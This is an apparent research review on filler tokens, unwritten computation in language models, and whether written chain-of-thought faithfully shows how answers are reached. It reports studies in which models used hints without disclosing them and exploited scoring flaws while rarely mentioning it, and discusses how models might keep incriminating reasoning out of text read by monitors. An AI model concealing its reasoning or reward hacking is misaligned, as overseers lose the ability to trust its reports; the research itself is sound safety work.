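Meaningless tokens, such as dots, give a model more positions at which it can work in parallel, but no more layers to work through in sequence. When a model writes out an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer, so the model can process it further. A dot can't carry a result back this way because it is the same whatever the model has computed.

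A 32-layer model therefore performs at most 32 successive stages of computation, whether it processes no dots or 300. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove a general version of this for an idealized transformer. If the number of blank tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input length, a transformer of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class for fixed-depth circuits with majority gates. Such a transformer cannot track five objects through an arbitrarily long list of swaps unless TC⁰ and NC¹ turn out to be equal. It can if it is also allowed to repeat a block of layers more times as the input grows.

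*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, with a more limited form of attention, even deciding whether a count is odd or even would require the number of dots to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length. With a written chain of thought, the number of steps only needs to grow in proportion to the input length.

Goyal and colleagues argue that extra tokens should help most when a task requires more independent operations than the question has tokens. Multiplying two four-digit numbers, for example, involves 16 single-digit products, but the question is only a few words long.

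*Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* concludes that the results with dots are evidence against long secret reasoning, since the steps of a long plan usually depend on each other. This is a fair reading of the theory, but as with other limits on depth, the theory doesn't show how much a model with many layers can do before reaching the limit.

### Gains without special training

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) reported that many recent models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. The main test used 907 mostly easy competition math problems. Models saw ten solved examples and had to answer immediately. Some runs put the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer, and others showed the problem five times.

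| Model | Problem only | With counting to 300 | Problem given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

For Opus 4.5, dots and the dummy Latin text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as counting. Filler helped much less than real reasoning, which let the model solve 90.6% of the problems. Filler helped more on generated arithmetic, raising the model's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, so the ability existed for well over a year before it was found in this test.

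Repeating the problem differs from adding filler because the model can process each word of the second copy using the whole problem, while in the first copy it can use only the words up to that point. This may be why repetition also helped models such as Qwen3-235B that gained little from counting.

Filler also helped with the questions that link unrelated facts through numbers. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. When asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, the model was right 80% of the time, up from 20%.

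The extra positions could produce these gains by giving the model more chances to retrieve a fact strongly enough or early enough. Each hop has to wait for the one before, but three hops are well within a large model's depth, so the model may fail because it retrieves a fact too weakly or too late.

### Following one addition through the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens at the filler positions in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. It uses four tasks with known intermediate values. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

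| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

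The real systems of equations also contained variables irrelevant to the answer, and Kimi K2 got a slightly easier set. Counting corrected 135 of DeepSeek V3's answers to 1,500 two-fact questions, but the net gain was small because counting also made some right answers wrong.

One of the paper's examples has the intermediate values 77 and 35, the atomic numbers of iridium and bromine. The model has to add them. Its prompt contains an instruction to reply with only the number, five solved examples with filler, the question, the filler and the word "Answer:". Without the filler, the model gets the sum wrong. With it, the model answers 112. The typical course of such an addition in DeepSeek V3, with ten dots, is as follows:

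1. **The dots read the question.** In the middle layers, they direct 5% to 12% of their attention to it, according to measurements on the one-fact task.
2. **The two numbers appear.** The logit lens most often finds the first number, here 77, at the first few dots and the second, 35, at later ones.
3. **The model adds them.** The sum, 112, appears in the last layers, just before the position where the answer begins.
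4. **The answer position reads the dots.** On the one-fact task, it gave the question up to 15.8% of its attention without filler. With ten dots, it gave the question only 3% to 4% at the same layer and the dots 13%.

When DeepSeek V3 gets a two-fact question wrong, the lens still shows both numbers but not their sum, so the model has recalled the facts but failed to add them.

The results on systems of equations fit the theory that filler adds positions but not layers. Without filler, the intermediate values appear at the answer position, each in a later layer than the one before. With 25 dots, they appear in the same order of layers but are spread across the dots. In a written chain of thought, each value appears just before the model writes it. Brauer and colleagues made this comparison by eye on one task, so it is only suggestive evidence that filler and written steps work differently.

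A model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model with its reasoning suppressed, did so in 71% of attempts when solved examples showed it how. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with counting as the filler.

### Moving the dots from one question to another

A number that the logit lens finds at a dot may not affect the answer. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues used a form of patching. Every layer stores vectors at each position that later positions use. They saved the vectors at the filler positions for one question, the donor, and used them to replace the vectors at the filler positions for another, the target.

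For example, the correct answer to the donor prompt might be Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the correct answer to the target prompt might be Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93, which is 135. If the dots encode the age, the swap should make the model more likely to answer 128 to the target prompt. In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the swap raised the donor's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

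The same test worked for values the model has to calculate. In the systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The swap changed the model's answer in about 35% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6%, so it disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced it. One likely reason is that the answer position still has direct access to the target question.

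The most precise version used two-fact questions that differed only in the first fact, with 53 filler positions. Replacing the 12 positions where the lens had found the first number produced 93% of the effect of replacing all 53, while replacing the other 41 had little effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the numbers at the filler positions and that the lens locates them correctly.

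### Recovering the hidden numbers

Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers at every filler position, subtracted the average over all questions, and added up the scores to get a list of 50 tokens. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 this list without the question and had it infer what the model had been computing.

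For one question, the top tokens included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ". The first five point to boron (element 5) and neptunium (element 93). Californium is element 98, so the list also seems to contain the sum of 5 and 93.

Sonnet's first two guesses included the right value, or both values for two-fact questions, in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. These figures cover only questions the model had answered correctly. Without Sonnet, the top two tokens of the relevant kind included the right value or values in 35% to 85% of cases.

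Sonnet's accuracy fell to about 1% when it got the list from a different question, so it was not simply guessing from the type of task. But it relied heavily on context. Its accuracy on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions dropped from 82% to 36% when the list contained only numbers. Sonnet added almost nothing on the equations, which have no helpful context, but their value was already easy to find. The method would be harder to use on a thought that no single word or number expresses, such as an intention. Brauer and colleagues also did not test models that were trying to hide anything.

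### Thirteen models and 17 kinds of filler

The results from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 don't hold for every model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. With ten solved examples in the prompt, the filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on longer arithmetic expressions. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick improved only on multiplication, and GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B improved on neither task.

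The largest apparent gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of replies, and the researchers discarded those, which probably left mostly easy problems. They could measure this bias in Opus 4.5, which accepts a prefill. Its accuracy with filler was 67.4% when they discarded replies with reasoning, but 57.0% when they used a prefill to prevent it.

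The team also compared 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, random numbers and the digits of pi. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy at multiplying numbers when the prompt had no solved examples. When the prompt had ten, all 17 raised it, by 2.1 points on average. The kinds that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most with ten. A negative result with one kind of filler and one prompt, as in most of the early tests, is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use filler.

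To see why the kind of filler matters, Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B count the variables in short pieces of code. Animal names helped it much more than Fibonacci numbers did. A probe that read the hidden states at the filler positions predicted the correct answer 70% of the time with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% with no filler, compared with 20% for guessing.

They also copied hidden states from the animal names to the Fibonacci numbers. Copying at any tested layer up to layer 30 closed over 90% of the accuracy gap, while copying at layer 70 or later did not help. The result for the first layers is less informative than it looks, because hidden states there are still close to the tokens themselves, so copying them is almost the same as changing the words.

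### Computation, attention or a cue

These gains have at least three possible explanations. The simplest is that the filler, or the sentence announcing it, acts as a cue about what kind of answer the tester expects. After a reader raised this objection, Greenblatt tested it on Opus 4.5 with the competition problems. Accuracy rose from the original 45.2% to 50.4% with unexplained filler, but only to 45.8% when the prompt mentioned filler and included none, so the tokens themselves account for this model's gain.

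Filler can still act as a cue that changes how other models reply. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right after ten examples, but close to 0% when animal names came before the answer. The names led it to abandon the short answer format and write at length. If filler can make a model abandon a format, it might also help a model keep to one, so testers should check the replies before they attribute a change in accuracy to hidden computation.

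A second explanation is that extra tokens change how the model distributes its attention, but aren't used to compute anything about the question. The best evidence comes from Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy on multiplication rose from 57.3% to 60.9% with counting as filler and no solved examples. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to all earlier text, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. Something other than computation on the question at those positions must therefore have caused the gain in this case.

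*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. Long rows of punctuation before the question mainly changed the output of attention in the first layer, and adjusting the model's internal values directly gave a similar improvement without the extra tokens. However, this mechanism can't explain most of the gains in the larger models, where the position of the filler matters. Repeating the word "pause" many times after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points, but repeating it before the question raised the score by only 1.6. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler before the question.

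Placement is a good test of the third explanation, added computation, because a model can use filler to work on a question only if the filler comes after the question. The placement and transplant results together are strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 use the dots to work on the problem. The evidence for Opus 4.5 is less direct because outside researchers can't inspect its hidden states. The masking result shows that a gain in accuracy alone doesn't establish hidden computation in any particular model.

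Filler also makes it harder to measure what a model can do without written reasoning by forcing it to answer immediately. A model that answers immediately can use only the positions in the prompt, and adding a few hundred meaningless tokens or a second copy of the question may raise its score. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do without written reasoning should therefore also try several kinds of filler and repetition.

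## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

When a model computes over a row of dots instead of written steps, readers have no reasoning to check. A chain of thought gives them steps to check, but those steps can be correct and still have played no part in producing the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added two numbers, but it gave that explanation only after answering. To test reasoning written before an answer, researchers have added a cue to the question and checked whether the reasoning mentions it, edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and tried to read the answer from the model's hidden states before the model writes it.

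### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In an early test of this kind, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models solved examples that favored a particular answer. Examples can do this if, for instance, the right option is always A. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned it.

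Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to test questions. One was a statement that a Stanford professor had chosen A. Another was a message that the model had unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. When a model changed its answer because of a hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The table shows how often it did, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

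| Model | All hints | Problematic hints |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 29% |

Models without reasoning training disclosed hints less often than these two. Extra reinforcement learning raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. The team also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw but mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

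Claude's reasoning averaged 1,439 tokens when it mentioned the hint and 2,064 when it didn't. This may be because hard questions lead to longer reasoning, and models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. That explanation is simpler than The Decoder's, which takes the extra length as a sign that models work hard to hide what they are doing.

These tests give good evidence that the reasoning omits something, because the researchers know that the hint changed the answer. They don't show that the rest of the reasoning had no effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection and tests it on replies that a hint test had labeled unfaithful. It replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. A chain that passes did influence the answer, but it is still an incomplete explanation because it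 doesn't tell the reader that the hint mattered.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Few users plant hints in their questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary prompts to look for unfaithful reasoning. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare two things, such as the release dates of two films. The two questions in each pair make the same comparison in opposite directions, so one answer should be yes and the other no. Fifteen models answered every question ten times with a step-by-step prompt.

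One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 198 times and to the second 126 times. It did not mention in its reasoning that the order of the places made a difference.

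A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favour either yes or no on similar questions, and do worse on the question in the pair whose correct answer was the opposite.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
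| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects only one pattern of unfaithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on only 2 of 4,834 pairs here, though it disclosed only a quarter of the hints it used. Its failure rate rose slightly when it could use up to 64,000 reasoning tokens, as it invented reasons to answer some questions it had declined for lack of information with a smaller budget.

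Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, in which changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the written reasoning may then accurately show how the model got from those facts to its answer. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models often kept their facts the same in one version of the question and altered them in the other. Probes could also partly predict, before the reasoning began, whether the model leaned towards yes or no. This is some evidence against the rival explanation, but an early leaning could itself affect which facts the model recalls.

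On hard math problems, models sometimes used an illogical step to reach the correct result and presented this as a proof. When asked about the step separately, the same models classified it as illogical.

### Cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake

If a model uses its written steps, changing them should change its answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 chains of thought for each question. In one test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In a second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

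In one problem, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the added mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model evidently used the altered figure. It got 6%, which was not among the options, and picked the nearby 4.67%.

The table shows how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where a cut or mistake could come.

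| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without and with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exams) | 12% | 21% | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% → 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

On LogiQA, writing out steps barely raised accuracy, yet the answer often depended on those steps. The steps must have corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. A near-zero gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores its written reasoning.

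Models also differed in how much they depended on the steps. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. On addition problems, larger models depended less on written steps, and models of any given size depended less on them when the sums were easier. This fits the idea that a model relies on its reasoning when it can't answer without it.

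If the answer stays the same after a mistake is added, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have used the reasoning but detected the mistake and worked around it. The test would count both as ignoring the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also say that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so they could rule out particular failures but not confirm that a chain was faithful.

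### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, extended this approach to 16 models, including commercial ones whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. They deleted one sentence of the written reasoning, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that produce the original answer when shown to the model one at a time with the question.

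| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

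In the review task, the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't raise accuracy much and few of its sentences are necessary. They call it "scaffolding" if it raises accuracy but the individual sentences don't matter, as with Kimi-K2.5 on math.

Low necessity is weaker evidence that the written reasoning is decorative than this suggests. Suppose a reply gives two reasons why a review is negative, each enough by itself. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so necessity is zero even if the model used both. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with *k* independent routes to an answer should have a necessity of at most 1/*k*. They conclude that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough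 to bring necessity to zero. The review also stays in the prompt, so the model always has it as another route.

They attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but the comparison behind this claim is weak. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4, so they put the model's reasoning mode in the group without such training based on its behavior. The DeepSeek models they tested are distilled versions, which learned from a larger model's reasoning. They also cite a contrary result from Han, Lee and Do (2026), who found in *RFEval* that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

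### A score of zero on a two-way question

Basu and Chakraborty also tested which models needed a chain of thought by asking for only the answer, with instructions such as "Answer with just positive or negative." Kimi-K2.5 classified 3% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 79% when it reasoned in writing. With three other versions of the instruction, it got none right, and MiniMax-M2.5 got between 0% and 1%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that these models "genuinely cannot produce correct answers" without working through their steps.

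The numbers don't support that, because guessing would be right about half the time. To get every review wrong by choosing between the two words, a model would have to recognize the sentiment and then state the opposite. The replies probably contained no answer the scoring program could read, as with Kojima and colleagues' low first score on StrategyQA.

Basu and Chakraborty argue that format did not cause the zero accuracy, because accuracy did not rise as the instructions became more explicit. But every version asked for one word and went through the same software, so one fault could have affected them all. For example, if the model used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning, every version would return an empty answer. The paper does not report how many answers were missing. Counting them, reading the raw replies and calculating accuracy on the readable ones would settle the question.

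Guessing would rarely produce the right number on GSM8K, so a near-zero score there is not below chance in the same way. But Kimi-K2.5's 94-point gain on GSM8K, the main example of scaffolding, is measured from a direct score of 2% that came from the same procedure.

The same reasoning casts doubt on o4-mini's result, the best in the table. Given the review and a single sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini returned to its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would match it half the time. Shuffling the sentences changed its answer in 91% of trials. If most of these replies were unreadable and each counted as a changed answer, the necessity score would be very high even if the model's answers did not depend on the steps.

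Basu and Chakraborty found and fixed this problem in another test, which involved sorting news articles by topic. Their program had picked up category names that Claude Opus mentioned in passing. Fixing the program raised the model's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

### When the last line contains the answer

Editing the reasoning can mislead researchers in another way if the text also states the answer. GSM8K's worked solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24." In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the first, middle or last third of such solutions and gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B. Errors in the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy, while errors in the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed only the answer line, the drop from corrupting the last third shrank from 76 points to 4.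 The larger drop therefore doesn't show that the important computation happens near the end.

Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Reasoning in the prompt | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

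The models mostly copied the answer from the last line of the reasoning, but they could use the rest of the reasoning when they had to. In a related test with no answer line, Qwen 2.5-3B got 58% right with the reasoning and 6% from the question alone. Qwen 2.5-7B adopted a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the reasoning, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question.

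The effect weakened in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong answer in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. The confound therefore matters most for studies of small models. The edit itself can also have odd effects. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers.

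The chains that Lanham and colleagues cut short usually stated the answer in their final steps, so some of the changed answers after late cuts on AQuA may come from losing that statement. This is less of a problem for their test with added mistakes, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the final line. In the sentence-removal test, a concluding sentence that gives the answer would make all the others less necessary.

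Garcia recommends checking how well a model does when given only the question, recording where the reasoning states its answer, and corrupting every part of it instead of just one. Testing with and without the line that states the answer would then show whether the stated answer explains the result.

How models read finished solutions doesn't show how they write their own, so Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B while it reasoned freely on GSM8K problems. The model answered 2% correctly when stopped after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% when allowed to finish. This model did not have the answers to these problems from the start.

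### Reading the answer before the text reaches it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for cases where the answer was there from the start. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss on easy exam questions from MMLU and hard science questions from GPQA Diamond. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the option the model would finally choose in three ways:

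- A probe read the hidden states for the text so far.
- A forced answer made the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and said which answer it pointed to, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss, the two benchmarks contrasted much less, with averages of 0.435 and 0.227. Because the measure compares rates of improvement, it would not detect a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount.

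On one easy question, about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On a question about printing a value in Python 3, by contrast, the probe first favored an answer that fits Python 2, then changed its prediction when DeepSeek-R1 noted the difference between the versions.

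Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative, which suggests that the reasoning is only for show. The evidence doesn't establish that, because a model that has a likely answer may still check it, and a check that confirms the answer leaves the probe's prediction unchanged. Still, most of the checking on MMLU seems to have been unnecessary, since stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy.

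Apparent changes of mind in the text were partly informative. In replies where the probe's confidence was high throughout, 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realization or a change of course, compared with 4.5% in other replies. But these steps did not reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

A probe may also detect the option a model is about to mention rather than the one it has settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the two. They applied both to Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate in an artificial reasoning task. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but its final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

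The result did not carry over to MMLU. With Qwen3-8B and a probe like Boppana and colleagues', the final answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned. On questions where both stages could be compared, accuracy was already 73% before the model first wrote the letter of its final answer. The early readings on easy exam questions are therefore unlikely to be explained by words the model was about to write. A probe can't settle whether the model was already committed to its answer at that point.

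The contrast between easy and hard questions may also be less sharp than it looks. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that, on difficult benchmarks, about 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens came after the predicted answer had changed for the last time. But the last change can be identified only after the reasoning ends, so the model could not have used it as a signal to stop checking.

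### "Right without the steps, so the steps were decoration"

People often draw this inference from a correct forced answer. It depends on three premises:

1. **The model worked out the answer without written steps.** It may have guessed, since a guesser gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, or it may have reasoned in a hidden channel. Repeated attempts and a check for reasoning tokens make this premise safer.
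2. **A model that doesn't need the steps doesn't use them.** Being able to answer directly doesn't prevent a model from following its own text when it has some. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested got 96% of ARC Easy right without steps, but mistakes in its reasoning still changed 7% of its answers.
3. **Steps that did nothing give a false account.** A model could identify John Lennon internally, find Yoko Ono, and only then write both names. The text would have had no effect on the answer, yet it would describe the computation correctly.

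*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without steps, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial belief was weak. This is further evidence that giving the same answer both ways is a poor measure of unfaithfulness.

The claim that a model's written steps did not influence its answer has to be tested on the steps. It becomes plausible if the answer can be identified before the steps begin and stays the same when steps are removed or mistakes are added to them. Even then, the result only concerns the steps' influence on the answer, and what they say may still be accurate.

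### "Wrong without the steps, so the steps did the work"

The opposite inference is stronger, but each of its premises can also fail:

1. **The model can't answer without written steps.** The forced reply may be empty, badly formatted or unlucky. Some models also do better when the tester repeats the question or adds filler tokens, so one failure doesn't establish a limit.
2. **The steps helped through what they state.** A chain of thought also gives the model more positions to compute at, and its last line may supply an answer to copy. A tester can compare real reasoning with filler, or with reasoning from another question, of the same length.
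3. **Steps that did the work report all of it.** A calculation can be essential while the reasoning leaves out a hint that also shaped the answer. The words might even carry information that people can't read. Lanham and colleagues checked for this by having a model reword the reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed, which is good evidence against a hidden code in that model but can't reveal an omitted cause.

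If all the checks succeed, the tester has shown that the content of the steps contributed to the answer. This is useful even if the steps leave out some of the reasoning, because a reader looking for a mistake or a harmful plan may need to see only the part that affected the answer.

### Tasks too long to do silently

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's written reasoning can help people oversee it. A model can feed a result from its later layers back to its first layer only by writing it down, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point. A monitor that reads the text therefore has a chance to notice the most serious kinds of harm, if they require such long reasoning and models write it in language people understand.

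The architectural part of the argument is sound for ordinary transformers. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, likewise conclude from a survey of the research that depth is the main limit on unwritten reasoning. The safety conclusion needs more, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge:

- **Necessary text may not be revealing text.** Some working has to appear, but the model could write harmless intermediate results and keep the incriminating part internal.
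- **Readability is a habit.** Models learn to use words much as people do because they train on human text. Further training that rewards only results could make their reasoning harder to understand.
- **Some harmful acts need little reasoning.** This may become more common as people routinely trust models with important tasks.
- **The threshold can move.** Models that do more internally need to write less, and a design that passes internal results back without words might not need to write any reasoning.

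GPT-6 Astra followed longer chains of facts without writing them down than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which is evidence that models are already getting better at unwritten reasoning. Those chains are short compared with a plan that has hundreds of dependent steps, so the argument is still persuasive for long tasks. But it gives little reassurance about a harmful decision that takes only a few steps.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to write from a tendency to do so. Models often state bad intentions, with phrases such as "Let's hack", when they may not have needed to write them down. A monitor can catch these statements, but on an easy task, a chain of thought without them is weak evidence that the model had no bad intentions.

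### What the four combinations support

The table applies when a tester asks one model the same question in both conditions. It holds only if the forced reply contains a readable answer and the model did no hidden reasoning before replying.

| With written steps | Forced answer | What the pair supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model did not need written steps here, unless it guessed. | Whether it used the steps when it wrote them, and whether they describe what it did |
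| Right | Wrong | The written steps probably helped, especially if the difference persists over repeated attempts. | Whether their content or the extra tokens helped, and whether they leave out another cause |
| Wrong | Right | The written steps may have led the model away from an answer it could give. If so, they did affect the result. | Whether the forced answer was a lucky guess, and which step did the damage |
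| Wrong | Wrong | The model probably lacks a fact or skill that the question needs. | Whether the steps record how it went wrong; editing them could show if the wrong answer depends on them |
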